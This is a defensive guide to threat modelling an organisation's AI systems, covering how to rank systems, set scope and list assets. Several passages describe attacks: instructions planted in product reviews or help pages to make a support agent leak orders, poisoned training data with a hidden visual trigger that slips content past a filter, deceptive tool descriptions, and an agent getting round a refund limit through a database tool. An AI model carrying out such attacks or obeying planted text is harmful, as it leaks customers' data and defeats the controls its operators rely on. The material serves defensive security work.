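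Mozilla tells analysts to spend little time on likelihood and to cut short any discussion of existing security controls. It identifies a service's owner as whoever would decide to switch it off during an incident. It considers an interview that runs past 60 minutes a failure.

The Mozilla interview and the three questions find different problems. The interview covers wrong data as well as stolen data, so it is good at detecting the harm from a bad fraud score. But it doesn't record who can write to the system's input, which is where prompt injection starts. It also needs a meeting for each service, so a register of 80 systems would take at least 40 hours. Using the three questions on the whole register and the interview on only the five or six leading systems takes about a day.

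### Eight systems worked through

Suppose a larger shop has the eight systems below.

| System | Reads untrusted content? | Reaches sensitive data or systems? | Changes something or sends data out? | Yes answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support agent | Yes: customer messages | Yes: all orders and addresses | Yes: refunds and email | 3 |
| Coding agent | Yes: public software packages | Yes: source code and keys | Yes: runs commands | 3 |
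| Staff chat assistant | Yes: web pages | Yes: files that staff upload | Yes: opens web addresses | 3 |
| Meeting transcriber | Yes: speech from outside guests | Yes: confidential meetings | Yes: emails the minutes | 3 |
| CV screening | Yes: CVs | Yes: applicants' details | No: only gives a score | 2 |
| Internal document search | Yes: suppliers' files | Yes: contracts | No: only shows answers | 2 |
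| Public FAQ bot | Yes: visitors' messages | No | No | 1 |
| Fraud scoring model | No: only payment records | Yes: card payments | No: only gives a score | 1 |

The team also scores each system in the traditional way, multiplying the impact of its worst credible harm by the likelihood of that harm in the coming year. The team rates both impact and likelihood from 1 to 5.

| System | Worst credible harm | Impact | Likelihood | Product |
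|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support agent | Leak of all customers' addresses, or thousands of false refunds | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Coding agent | Malicious code on the live website | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| CV screening | Unfair rejection of hundreds of applicants | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Fraud scoring model | Large fraud goes unnoticed, or honest customers cannot pay | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Staff chat assistant | Leak of confidential files | 3 | 4 | 12 |
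| Public FAQ bot | Wrong answers and complaints | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Meeting transcriber | Confidential minutes reach outsiders | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Internal document search | An employee reads a contract they should not see | 3 | 2 | 6 |

The support agent ranks first under both methods, with the coding agent close behind. The rankings differ further down. The meeting transcriber is in the top group on the three questions but comes seventh when the scores are multiplied, while the fraud model is in the bottom group on the questions but ties for third. Multiplication also puts the FAQ bot above the transcriber, because frequent complaints score higher than an occasional leak of confidential minutes.

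The support agent and the coding agent tie on impact at 5, and either could harm every customer. The other criteria favour the support agent. Its developers are already changing it because the shop plans to let it pay larger refunds starting in ten weeks, and the head of customer service has asked for a review. A supplier makes the coding agent, so the shop can change its settings but not its design, and the developers who use it have not agreed who should own it.

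The team can test how stable this result is by changing one score. If it lowers the support agent's likelihood from 4 to 2, the product drops from 20 to 10 and the agent falls from first place to joint fifth with the FAQ bot, but its place in the impact ranking doesn't change. If the team instead lowers the support agent's impact from 5 to 4, its product is 16, which is still the highest, but the coding agent overtakes it in the impact ranking. So one changed score can alter either ranking, though an error in likelihood is more probable because that score is usually less certain. When one changed score reverses the top two systems, either is a reasonable choice, and the team should pick one and begin.

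The questions come from work on agents that follow instructions and use tools, so they place the fraud and CV models too low. Fraudsters choose the amounts and timing of their payments and can learn from refusals which patterns get through, even though a fraud model cannot obey a sentence hidden in a payment record. The model has no tools, but another program uses its score to decide whether to block a customer's card. Similarly, a recruiter may never open a CV that receives a low score.

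These models can also do harm without an attacker. Microsoft advises threat modellers to include accidents, for example when people rely too heavily on a model's output or use the model for a purpose its designers did not intend. A CV-screening model that marks down applicants with career breaks could reject hundreds of people before anyone notices.

The correction is to also ask whether each system's output decides, or strongly influences, something important about people or money. If it does, the system goes in the top group regardless of the answers to the other three questions. In the example, this adds CV screening and fraud scoring to the top group, so only the document search and the FAQ bot can wait.

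When six of eight systems fall in the top group, the sort barely narrows the choice. This will often happen in registers with many agents. McKerchar observes in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a blog post for the security company Sophos, that the agents companies already use often meet all three conditions. In that case, the sort mainly helps to decide which owners to interview later.

### Whether multiplying impact by likelihood fails

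Microsoft argues that multiplying impact by likelihood does not work for systems used on a massive scale. A failure that occurs once in a million interactions gets a low likelihood score, which encourages people to dismiss it, but it may happen thousands of times a day.

A system that handles three billion interactions a day and fails once per million would fail 3,000 times a day, or about 1.1 million times a year. At the same rate, the shop's support agent, with 2,000 conversations a day, would fail about once every 16 months. If each failure costs £40, the expected annual loss is about £44 million for the large system and £29 for the shop.

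Those sensible results also come from multiplication, so the error in Microsoft's example lies partly in the number that people multiply. "Once in a million" is a probability per interaction, but a risk ranking should be based on the number of failures per year. A team can avoid this mistake by multiplying the failure rate by the yearly number of interactions before assigning a likelihood score.

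Yearly frequencies do not solve the other problems with multiplication. Likelihood is hard to estimate, and Mozilla's *Assessing Security Risk* adds that it changes quickly as people discover vulnerabilities and reconfigure services. The likelihood of a deliberate attack is even harder to estimate, because the attacker does not wait for a failure to happen by chance and can send a message that works a thousand times. In the tests of the 12 defences, an analyst who trusted the original reports would have scored the likelihood of a successful attack as 1, but the adaptive attacks would have justified a 5.

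A scale from 1 to 5 is also too coarse to multiply. If 1 means once a century and 5 means once a week, the real frequencies differ by a factor of 5,200, but the scores differ by a factor of five. More elaborate scales can have a similar weakness. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) cites a finding that scores from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual method of rating software flaws, vary too little to separate individual attacks on language models. The paper therefore rates how easily an attacker could complete each whole path through a system, and separately assigns an impact to the attacker's goal. In its example of a medical assistant, a leak of patient records has the same impact however the attacker got in.

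Finally, some losses are unacceptable however rare they are. A 1% yearly chance of losing £100 million has the same expected cost as a guaranteed loss of £1 million every year. But a company worth £50 million would survive the £1 million losses for years and might not survive a single £100 million loss. The same applies to serious harm to people.

Microsoft recommends setting priority by impact and choosing the response by likelihood. Staff can review each case of a rare but severe failure, while a frequent one needs automatic controls. Ranking by impact suits the choice of a first system because the team needs only a rough order. It could still lead the team to prioritise very unlikely disasters, so the harm has to be credible. Mozilla has doubts about estimates but considers some accuracy about likelihood essential to assessing risk. At this stage, the best quick evidence of likelihood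 is whether the harm has already happened with this system or a similar product.

### The riskiest system or the smallest

Practitioners disagree about whether a team's first threat model should cover its riskiest system. At the lowest maturity level of OWASP SAMM, a model for improving software security, an organisation analyses its high-risk applications as needed, using simple checklists and avoiding lengthy workshops. The *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE), recommends that organisations exploring agents treat them as a priority because agents often hold elevated credentials.

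In *I want to Threat Model, but I don't know where to start*, a post on a practitioners' forum, Ajay advises starting with the smallest and simplest application or workflow. He considers even one newly identified threat a significant result. Another contributor recommends a small project with an open-minded team. A third describes an organisation that analysed everything new and worked through its existing systems in order of criticality.

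The argument for starting with the riskiest system is that the danger already exists and would remain during a month spent on a harmless one. The argument for starting with a small system is that beginners make mistakes and underestimate the work, and an unfinished analysis of a large system may lead to no fixes. The disagreement is mostly about whether the team can finish the analysis. None of these sources has compared the two approaches in practice.

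Shostack, in *Rolling Out a Threat Modeling Program*, takes a middle position. He wants a pilot project that is important but on which the company's survival does not depend, because the people running a "bet the company" project will accept as few unknowns as possible. It should carry some security risk, since otherwise the exercise will be dull, and its leaders should know about that risk. He asks several participants for about a day each, which they spend in separate meetings:

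- a short discussion of goals;
- one to two hours drawing the system;
- one to two hours on what could go wrong;
- one to two hours sorting the findings and discussing fixes;
- one hour assessing how the work went.

A team can often satisfy both sides by choosing the riskiest system and analysing one part of it. The shop could start with the support agent's refund function and leave the others for later. This is the best choice if the system is already live, the owner cooperates and at least one person in the team has threat modelled ordinary software.

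A small system is the better start if nobody on the team has done threat modelling before, if the company's survival depends on the riskiest system, or if that system's owner cannot spare a day in the next month. In the example, the document search would make a better exercise than the FAQ bot because it holds contracts, which need protecting. The team should finish within two weeks and, before it begins, set a date for analysing the riskiest system. If that date slips twice, the organisation is using the small system to avoid the difficult one. Until the riskiest system is analysed, the organisation can reduce what it can do, for instance by lowering the refund limit or switching off a tool.

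In their joint guide, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and should extend the agents' access and independence in phases. This advice concerns the order in which to deploy agents, and it does not imply that a security team should analyse low-risk systems first. If the shop analysed its systems in that order, it would study a harmless pilot while the support agent continued to pay refunds. If the shop followed the deployment advice strictly, it would reduce the support agent's powers at once, but it would still need to examine the agent before restoring them.

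The guide also shows why a low-risk label can mislead. In one invented scenario, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. An attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component, uses the agent to reach account-management functions, then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. When the team judges the worst credible harm, it should therefore consider the system's connections as well as its own task.

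### Choosing the second system

After the first analysis, the team corrects any scores in the ranking that turned out to be wrong. For example, it may have learned that several applications share the support agent's service account, which would raise the impact of each.

The next system to analyse is normally the highest-ranked one remaining. If two are close, the team should prefer the one that belongs to a different department. Shostack notes that repeating the work with the same small team gives stronger evidence that the work is useful, but the lessons may apply only to that team. In the shop, the coding agent ranks next and other people run it, so it meets both conditions once it has an owner. CV screening or fraud scoring could follow, which would show whether the method also works for a predictive model.

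A quarterly check of the ranking is enough if nothing important changes. Some events should reopen it at once:

- **A "no" becomes a "yes".** If the document search gains a button that emails results, it has three yes answers instead of two.
- **The system reaches many more people**, for example when a pilot opens to the public.
- **A control disappears or a default setting changes.** As Willison reports, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions in most plans for its coding agent, Claude Code, from 14 August 2026. A company that relied on developers to approve each action would have to reconsider its coding agent's score.
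- **An incident affects the system or a similar product.**
- **A launch or contract date moves forward.**

A change can also lower a score. In June 2026 OpenAI began offering a "Lockdown Mode" for some ChatGPT accounts, which limits the outgoing requests that could carry stolen data. If the shop's staff chat assistant had a similar setting and an administrator enforced it for everyone, the third answer might become "no". The mode does not stop prompt injection, so a manipulated assistant could still give employees false answers.

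If a reopened ranking puts a different system first, the team should still finish the analysis in progress, unless the system now ranked first is live and could do severe harm before that analysis ends. If a system that the team has already analysed gains a function, OWASP SAMM advises examining only the new function.

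## Setting the scope of the first analysis

A scope statement is a one-page record of what an analysis covers, what it leaves out and why, and when it will count as finished. The team writes it after choosing a system and before drawing the full diagram. After choosing the shop's support agent, for example, the team still has to decide whether to examine the supplier's model, the payment service that the agent calls, or the harm from an honest mistake.

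Experienced teams also find this step difficult. For *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 security specialists at seven large organisations about conventional systems. They report that the scope can be ill-defined if threat modelling starts too early and too large if it starts too late. The scope is more likely to be too large for a live system such as the support agent.

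### What goes on the page

| Field | What to write | What tends to happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| User task | One thing a person does with the system, from the request to its last effect | Discussion drifts from feature to feature |
| Components in and out | Every part the task touches and every tool the model could call meanwhile; for each part left out, a reason and a responsible person | Everyone assumes someone else has checked the missing part |
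| Life-cycle stages | Planning, development, deployment, operation or improvement | The team forgets next month's model update |
| Adversaries | Who might attack, and what access they start with | The list fills with threats that have no plausible attacker |
| Kinds of harm | Attacks only, or accidents as well | The same argument returns at every meeting |
| Assumptions about suppliers | What the team takes on trust, and what follows if it is false | A guess turns into a fact |
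| People needed | Names, and the hours each has promised | The one person who knows the refund code is on holiday |
| Time limit | Total hours and an end date | The analysis competes with other work and loses |
| Finishing condition | Something that a person who missed the meetings could check | The work stops when people get tired |

*Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026), a reference guide for organisations adopting AI, divides the life cycle into five stages. For a system already in use, the operation and improvement stages usually matter most, because improvement includes new models, prompts and tools.

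Almost every scope page for a language model should include the assumption that prompt injection can succeed. Amazon Web Services' *Securing generative AI* recommends also assuming that the user can read the whole prompt and make the model produce any output. Writing these assumptions down at the start saves the team from spending a session on how well the model resists manipulation.

### Who controls which parts

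AWS's Generative AI Security Scoping Matrix sorts AI systems into five levels of ownership. AWS calls these levels "scopes", which are different from the scope of an analysis. AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* gives the current definitions.

| AWS level | What the organisation controls | Questions for the supplier | Questions for the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 1: a consumer service on public terms | Only the data it puts in | Usually none beyond reading the terms: does the service train on what users enter? | What may staff enter? Should we block the service? |
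| Scope 2: a business application with AI features, under contract | Its data, and the roles and permissions it sets | Do you train on our data, and can we opt out? Who else receives it? What have independent auditors found? | Who can see which records? What outside content does the feature read, and what can it change? |
| Scope 3: its own application on someone else's model | The application and its data | How do you protect the model and our prompts? Which filters do you run? | What goes into the prompt? Does every tool check who the user is? Who can call the model directly? |
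| Scope 4: a model it has fine-tuned, meaning trained further on its own examples | Also the examples and the tuned model | Who on your side can reach our examples and our tuned model? | Where did the examples come from? Might we have to delete any? Who may use the result? |
| Scope 5: a model it trains from scratch | Everything | None about the model, though bought data still has a supplier | Who could alter the training data? Who checks the model before release? |

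The contract distinguishes Scope 2 from Scope 1, so a paid subscription on ordinary consumer terms still belongs in Scope 1. When a supplier adds AI to a product the organisation already uses, AWS advises checking whether the existing contract covers the new feature. AWS also suggests five questions for such suppliers. Two concern intellectual property and can go to the lawyers. None covers what untrusted content the feature reads or what it can change, so the team has to add those two questions.

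In Scope 3, the team is responsible for more than many teams expect. AWS describes a chatbot that looks up a customer's last ten orders. The application sends the signed-in customer's identity with every request, and the order service returns only that customer's orders, so someone who writes "pretend that I'm customer Y" still gets their own orders. The team has to build both parts of that protection, however good the supplier's model is. If it also runs the model on its own servers, it has to check that the model files are genuine and unaltered.

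AWS expects few organisations to train a large generative model from scratch, but notes that many train predictive models. The shop's fraud model is therefore closest to Scope 5.

AWS recommends evaluating the supplier's risks and mitigations at Scopes 1 and 2, and reserves threat modelling for Scopes 3 to 5. That division is too strict for purchased agents. The shop's coding agent is Scope 2 because the shop bought it under a contract, but the shop decides which code and passwords the agent can reach. A team can analyse those decisions without seeing the supplier's code.

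### How freely the system can act

Ownership is a poor guide to how much damage a system could do. In November 2025 AWS published a second matrix, this one for agents. *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* separates agency, the range of actions a system is able and permitted to take, from autonomy, how far it acts without a person's decision. It has four levels, which AWS illustrates with an agent that arranges meetings.

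| Level | The meeting agent | Questions for the supplier | Questions for the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 1: no agency | Finds free times, and the user books the meeting | Does software enforce read-only access, or only an instruction to the model? | Could the agent still send out what it reads? |
| Scope 2: prescribed agency | Suggests a time and sends the invitation once the user approves | Can any action bypass approval? What does the approver see? | Who approves, and would they recognise a bad request? |
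| Scope 3: supervised agency | Picks a time and books it after the user asks for a meeting | Can we set limits and stop a task midway? What do the logs record? | What is out of bounds? Whose identity does the agent use? Who watches it? |
| Scope 4: full agency | Learns from a meeting summary that six people agreed to meet on Friday, and books it unasked | Can the agent give itself new tools or disable oversight? | What can set it off, and who can write to that source? |

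AWS describes the security challenges at each level but does not divide them between supplier and customer. The division in the table suits a purchased agent, but a team that has built its own has to address the challenges in both columns.

Agency and autonomy increase together across the four levels, although AWS itself points out that an agent can have a lot of one and little of the other. *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025) proposes adding further dimensions. Classifying the system by its most autonomous action is enough for a first analysis. The shop's support agent pays small refunds without approval when a customer writes in, so it is Scope 3 in both matrices.

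### One user task or the whole product

The main argument for analysing one task is that it takes less time. A participant in the study by Verreydt and colleagues said that the work in STRIDE grows exponentially as an application gains data flows. Other participants said that teams hesitate to start on large systems and lose interest in long sessions. The argument for analysing the whole product is that threats often appear where parts connect, and a narrow scope can leave out one side of a connection.

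In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three AI-specific threat modelling methods to a smaller company's software, which reads customers' emails and writes market reports. The system had ten processes and 27 data flows, but they analysed only four processes that use a language model and the flows into and out of them. They compared the results with the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a widely used list of risks. All three methods found data poisoning and leaks of sensitive information, and two found prompt injection. None found threats from the software supply chain, from unsafe handling of the model's output, or from giving the model too much power to act.

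The researchers attribute these gaps to the methods. The narrow scope may also have contributed, because a bad output does its damage when another program or a person uses it. The study can't separate the two explanations.

Following one task from beginning to end avoids most of this problem. For the shop, that means tracing a refund from the customer's message to the money leaving the account, including any services that contain no AI. An attacker doesn't have to keep to the task, so if the model can call the email tool while it handles a refund, that tool is in scope even though no refund requires it. If several tasks share one prompt and one set of tools, the team should treat them as a single task.

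One complete task is a better default scope for a first analysis than the whole product. The whole product is a sensible scope when it has only one or two tasks and its diagram fits comfortably on a page.

### Training and fine-tuning

A team that uses a hosted model can usually leave training out of the first analysis, because it can't inspect the supplier's training data or change the resulting model. In the study by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, the company's developers rated one method lower than the other two for finding relevant threats. The researchers suggest this was because much of that method concerns attacks on models, and the company doesn't develop models.

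Training belongs in the scope when the organisation's own data changes the model. AWS explains that deleting a single record from a fine-tuned model requires repeating the tuning, and that the model can't restrict who sees what it has learned. If the shop tuned its support agent on old conversations, the agent might repeat one customer's details to another. The reliable way to prevent this is to remove those details before training, so an analysis of only the live system would come too late.

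Predictive models need the same attention. If the shop retrains its fraud model on past payments, a fraud that nobody noticed enters the training data as an honest payment and makes the next version slightly worse.

Training is in scope if anyone could influence a future version of the model through data that the organisation supplies. This can apply even to a purchased service, if the supplier trains on customers' conversations. Retrieved documents and memory are always in scope, because they affect the model's answers without any training.

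### Accidents as well as attacks

Microsoft wants threat models to give accidents and other human-centred harms as much weight as attacks. It points out that people accept incorrect output partly because the system's design makes errors hard to spot, and a threat model can examine that design.

A security team may have good reasons to refuse to cover mistakes that no attacker caused. Its members may be no better than anyone else at judging advice about delivery times, and an assistant can be wrong in so many ways that discussing them could take up all the team's meetings. The product team may also be testing the quality of the answers already. But a wrong refund costs the same whether a fraudster or a misunderstanding caused it, and the same limit in the payment code can restrict the loss in both cases.

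If the team leaves accidents out of the scope, its method is unlikely to find them. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues surveyed seven developers, who gave all three methods their lowest marks for finding problems that involve people as well as technology.

A workable compromise is to include accidents when an output leads to an action or to a decision about people or money. General accuracy and tone can stay with the product team, as long as the scope statement names the person who tests them. For each output in scope, the team can ask where a wrong answer could spread, who should check it, and when trusting it would become dangerous. These questions follow a proposal by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues for future methods. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* recommends showing users how uncertain an output is when it supports an important decision.

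### The "never do" list

Microsoft recommends deciding early which actions are unacceptable regardless of the system's instructions or the user's request. The team attaches a short list of these actions to the scope statement, and five to ten entries are enough.

Each entry should name an action, a limit, the control that enforces the limit, and a test with a clear pass or fail.

| Too vague | Testable | Test |
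|---|---|---|
| Never leak customer data | Never returns an order that belongs to anyone except the signed-in customer | While signed in as customer X, ask the order service for customer Y's order |
| Never pay excessive refunds | Never refunds more than an order cost, counting all refunds on it | Ask the refund function for half the price three times |
| Never send spam | Never emails any address except the one on the customer's account | Ask the email tool to write to an outside address |

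The tester sends these requests directly to the tool from the agent's own account, bypassing the model, because a refusal in the chat window shows only that the model refused on that occasion. David C and AWS both want fixed controls outside the model, but these work only if every route passes through them. An agent can get around a refund limit if it also has a database tool that can write to the payments table.

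If no control covers an entry, the team adds it to the list of threats. Microsoft says a team should reconsider any feature it cannot defend without unacceptable harm to the people involved.

Rules about what the model may say are harder to test. The shop might want the agent never to give wrong information about allergens, but ordinary code can't recognise every wrong sentence. The shop could route allergen questions to the application, which would show the list directly from the product record. Otherwise, it can only set an accuracy target and measure the agent against it. Even 500 correct answers in a row would be compatible with an error rate of about 0.6%, so the shop should list the rule as a quality target rather than under "never".

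### Who attends

According to Verreydt and colleagues, the usual participants are the developers, the product owner and an architect, with someone from the security team to guide the discussion. An AI system needs a slightly different group.

| Person | What they know that the others do not |
|---|---|
| Developer of the application | What the code really puts into the prompt, and which planned checks nobody has built |
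| Product owner | What the next release will add, and which features the business could give up |
| Customer service employee | What customers actually ask, and when colleagues stop checking the answers |
| Engineer for the order and refund services | What those services accept from any caller |
| Security facilitator | How attackers have broken similar systems |
| Data scientist, for tuned or predictive models | Where the training data came from, and which cases the model gets wrong |

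Some of the Dutch specialists also wanted incident responders to attend, because they know which weaknesses attackers actually exploit, but responders rarely have time. A short conversation with a responder before the first session is a reasonable substitute. Written questions should go to suppliers at the same time, since the answers may take weeks.

The facilitator should stop one or two people from dominating, which the specialists gave as one reason why others lose interest.

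### How long it takes and when to stop

The best field evidence on how much effort threat modelling takes concerns conventional systems. In 2017, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught threat modelling to 25 people at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city's government networks (*The Battle for New York*). None had applied a threat modelling method before. After an hour of training, each person analysed their own area of work, which took about 37 minutes on average. Together they proposed 147 protective measures. By their own account, 33% of these were new, 31% improved on existing defences and 36% were already adequately in place.

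Thirty days later, 20 of the 25 said they had made the method part of their routine. Over 120 days, the measures the organisation adopted blocked 541 intrusion attempts, prevented the hijacking of five privileged accounts and led to the repair of three server vulnerabilities.

These results are encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, so some other form of security training might have done as well. The participants were volunteers who worked alone, without drawing a full data flow diagram. They used a method called Center of Gravity to look for the asset on which everything else depends. The 37 minutes are therefore a poor estimate for a group that has to find out how an AI system works. Two of the organisation's leaders reviewed the plans and considered only 16 of the 25 detailed enough to carry out.

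Evidence about AI systems is weaker. The seven developers in the 2026 study rated each method's effort after reading a report about it, without having used the method themselves, and the researchers published no figures in hours.

Shostack's pilot schedule of about a day per participant is a sensible starting point for the time limit. Five people would spend roughly 40 hours in total, and two weeks is enough to fit the meetings in. Threat Modeling Connect's *How many threat models does your team create in a year?* cites a survey in which most companies made between 10 and 100 threat models a year. A single team that makes ten a year has about five weeks for each.

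The organisations that Verreydt and colleagues studied generally had no strict rule for when an analysis was finished. Their sessions usually ended when nobody could think of new threats or when the group had covered the whole diagram. Running out of ideas is a poor signal for beginners, who may simply be tired. A first-time team can call the analysis finished when:

- it has examined every flow that crosses a trust boundary;
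- every "never do" entry has a control and a test, or appears among the threats;
- every threat that ranks high has an owner, a response and a date.

If time runs out before the team has examined every flow, the team lists the remaining flows and stops. The owner can then decide whether they justify another session.

### Signs of a bad scope

The team can find most problems with the scope by drawing a rough sketch of the system while still writing the scope statement. If the sketch won't fit on one page with readable labels, the scope contains too many tasks, and the team should remove one. The email system that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied has 27 flows, which is probably about as much as one page can hold.

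The team labels each component with the name of the person who could change it. If a component has no name beside it, nobody will fix what the analysis finds there, so the system's owner has to appoint someone before the work continues. One of the Dutch specialists thought that assuming another team would act was a bigger problem than inconsistent diagram symbols.

A single box labelled "the model" is another warning sign. The hosted model can be one box because the team controls nothing inside it, but people often use the label to cover prompt assembly, retrieval, memory, filters and the code that runs the tools as well. The team makes most of its own decisions in those parts. Asking the developer what happens between the customer pressing "send" and the model receiving any text will usually reveal the separate parts.

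The team should check who must answer its open questions. If all the hard ones are for the supplier, the team has probably overlooked its own responsibilities, particularly in Scope 3. It can rewrite each question as if the supplier will never reply. For example, "Does the model resist prompt injection?" becomes "How much could the refund function pay out if a prompt injection succeeds?", which the shop's own engineers can answer.

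## Listing the system's assets and the models, data and suppliers it depends on

The asset list covers one system and records what the team must protect and what the system depends on. The scope statement sets the list's limits, so the list for the shop's support agent covers the refund task, including parts that belong to suppliers.

### How to make the list

1. The application's developer talks through the task from beginning to end, and the facilitator writes down everything the system reads, stores, runs or pays for.
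2. For each item, the team asks which passwords, keys or tokens it uses and who else holds a copy. Each of these gets its own entry.
3. The team fills in five fields: what the asset is, where it lives, who can change it, which property matters most, and what follows if that property fails.
4. It adds less tangible assets, such as customers' trust in the answers.
5. It marks everything that comes from outside and asks how each of those things could change.
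6. Someone who missed the meeting picks three entries and checks them against the live system.

The property is confidentiality (only the right people can read the asset), integrity (nobody has altered it wrongly) or availability (it works when people need it). Part of the list for the support agent might look like this:

| Asset | Where it lives | Who can change it | Property | What follows if it fails |
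|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders and addresses | Order database | Order service, customer service staff | Confidentiality | Strangers learn where customers live |
| Refund function | Payment service | Payments engineers | Integrity | The shop pays false refunds |
| System prompt | Code repository | Five developers | Integrity | The agent applies wrong rules to every customer |
| Help articles and their index | Hosted search service | Content staff, search supplier | Integrity | Customers get false policies |
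| Product reviews | Shop database | Any customer | Integrity | A stranger's instructions reach the model |
| Conversation logs | Logging supplier's cloud | The application, logging supplier | Confidentiality | Complaints and personal details leak |
| Key for model A | Secrets store, perhaps old laptops | Platform team | Confidentiality | A thief uses the model at the shop's expense |
| Model A | Supplier's servers | The supplier | Availability | Chat stops and customers wait for staff |

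"Who can change it" includes anyone who can add to the asset, though people tend to name only the administrators. The entry for product reviews therefore lists "any customer". Where confidentiality matters most, the team should also note who can read the asset. It should choose one property per entry, because marking all three doesn't show what to protect first.

### What an attacker gains from AI-specific assets

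Someone who reads the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, learns the refund rules and the names of the tools. The scope statement assumes that users can read the prompt, so it should not contain passwords. Altering the prompt does more damage than reading it, because the change affects every conversation.

A retrieval store usually holds documents and their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each passage and let software find passages on a similar topic. Someone who steals the store gets confidential documents from many departments at once. The embeddings need the same protection as the text, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct much of a passage from them. An attacker who can add a document can also choose when it takes effect by choosing its topic. For example, a planted page about damaged parcels will tend to appear in the prompt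 when a customer asks about a damaged parcel.

Memory is most dangerous when customers share it, because one customer's message can then affect the answers others get. The entry should therefore record whose conversations can write to the memory, whose can read it, and how long notes remain.

Tool descriptions are the text given to a model to explain what each tool does. Changing a description can redirect the model's requests even if the tool's code stays the same. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and that attackers publish malicious tools under names similar to those of legitimate ones.

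Training and fine-tuning data can leak through the finished model, and an attacker can corrupt the data without being able to read or edit existing records. *Threat Modeling for AI*, by the Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), describes a filter that rejects offensive advertisements. An attacker contributes harmless advertisements that carry a faint visual pattern, and the model learns to associate the pattern with acceptable advertisements. The attacker then adds the pattern to an offensive advertisement to get it past the filter. The paper adds that someone who alters only the temporary copies of the data used during training may leave no trace, since developers rarely save them.

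Model weights are the numbers that a model has learned. A customer of a hosted model doesn't have its weights, but the shop has the weights of its own fraud model. A fraudster with a copy could test payments on it until one passed, without the failed attempts appearing in the shop's logs. Someone who could replace the weights file would control every score the model produces.

Evaluation sets and their results show where a model fails, so Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe them as a possible guide for attackers. Tampering with them can also let a bad release pass its tests.

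Logs of conversations contain whatever customers typed, including passwords and card numbers, and often the results of tool calls as well.

### Wording the less tangible assets

Microsoft lists user safety, user trust and the integrity of agent actions among the common assets of an AI system. It says that teams often under-protect abstract assets such as trust, even though failures there cause the most lasting damage. It gives no data for this, but such assets are easy to neglect, because user trust isn't stored anywhere and is never visibly lost on a particular day.

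The team can rewrite each of these as something a particular person relies on, then add an event that would count as a failure and the record where it would appear.

| Abstract asset | Wording for the list | Event that counts as a failure | Where it shows up |
|---|---|---|---|
| User trust | Customers can rely on what the agent tells them about their refund | The agent confirms a refund that the payment service never made | Comparison of conversation logs with payments |
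| Integrity of agent actions | Every refund answers a request from the customer who placed the order | A refund has no matching request | Same comparison, in the other direction |
| User safety | Allergen answers match the product record | An answer omits an allergen | Weekly sample of answers |
| Integrity of instructions | The live prompt is the version that a developer approved | The two texts differ | Automatic comparison after each release |

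These entries need an owner like any other. If nobody checks the record in the last column, the team won't recognise the failure when it happens. Customer complaints are useful additional evidence, but a customer who receives a false refund has no reason to complain.

### The asset-centred method step by step

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues turn an asset list into an analysis in five steps:

1. For each stage of the system's life, the team lists the assets it controls and what an attacker could do to each one, such as read it, change it, add to it or run it.
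2. For each asset that comes from outside, the team writes down what someone may already have done to it. It can limit these assumptions if it gives a reason, such as the producer's reputation, records of the asset's origin, or the fact that many independent researchers have examined it.
3. The team breaks each known attack down into the assets it requires and the least access that would be enough for each.
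4. It compares the requirements with the access recorded in the first two steps. If some combination meets every requirement, the attack is in scope. Otherwise, the team records which requirement failed.
5. It chooses mitigations for the attacks in scope.

Suppose an attacker plants instructions in a product review to make the support agent email them another customer's order. The attacker needs to add a review, have the agent look up someone else's order, and have it send email to an outside address. Any customer can write a review. If the agent's account can open every order and the email tool accepts any address, the attack is in scope. If the shop restricts the tool to the address on the customer's account, the attack fails because the agent can't email an outside address. Recording this reason lets anyone who later wants to loosen the restriction see what it prevents.

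The distinction between changing an asset and adding to it is especially useful for language models, because many people who can't edit a help article can still add text that the model reads.

The researchers tell defenders to consider different attackers separately, but the comparison step in their printed procedure checks each requirement against one combined pool of capabilities. An attack could then appear feasible because an employee has half of the necessary access and a stranger has the other half. Recording the kind of attacker beside each capability avoids this.

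The published case study also has little on agents. It covers a company's document search system and lists seven assets: the source documents, the embedding model, the database of embeddings, the language model, the fine-tuning data, the users' queries and the responses. The list omits system prompts, memory and tool descriptions, so a team with an agent has to add them. According to the analysis, the data stores were well protected, but a cleverly written prompt might get past the filter.

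### Starting from assets, attackers or known attacks

A team could also begin with a catalogue of attacks, such as MITRE ATLAS, and ask whether each one would work on its system. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues object that the team must then re-examine the product for every attack, and often can't see enough of its suppliers' systems to judge. They are arguing for their own method, though, and have not tested it against the catalogue approach. A catalogue includes techniques that newcomers would never think of, but it tends to miss weaknesses specific to one product, such as a refund function that pays out half the price three times.

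Starting from attackers means asking who would want to harm the system and what they would try. This produces believable scenarios and helps rank them, but it tends to miss accidents, as well as criminals with no interest in the organisation who take whatever a compromised supplier lets them reach.

Anything missing from an asset list gets no analysis, and people can abuse a system without harming its obvious assets. A stranger who uses the shop's agent to write school essays steals no data and alters nothing, so the analysis will miss this abuse unless the list includes the budget for the model.

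Assets are the better starting point for a first analysis because the team knows its own system much better than it knows attacks on AI. Once the list is ready, the team can spend half an hour checking a catalogue for anything it overlooked. The Intel researchers also recommend combining the two approaches.

### Dependencies that can change without notice

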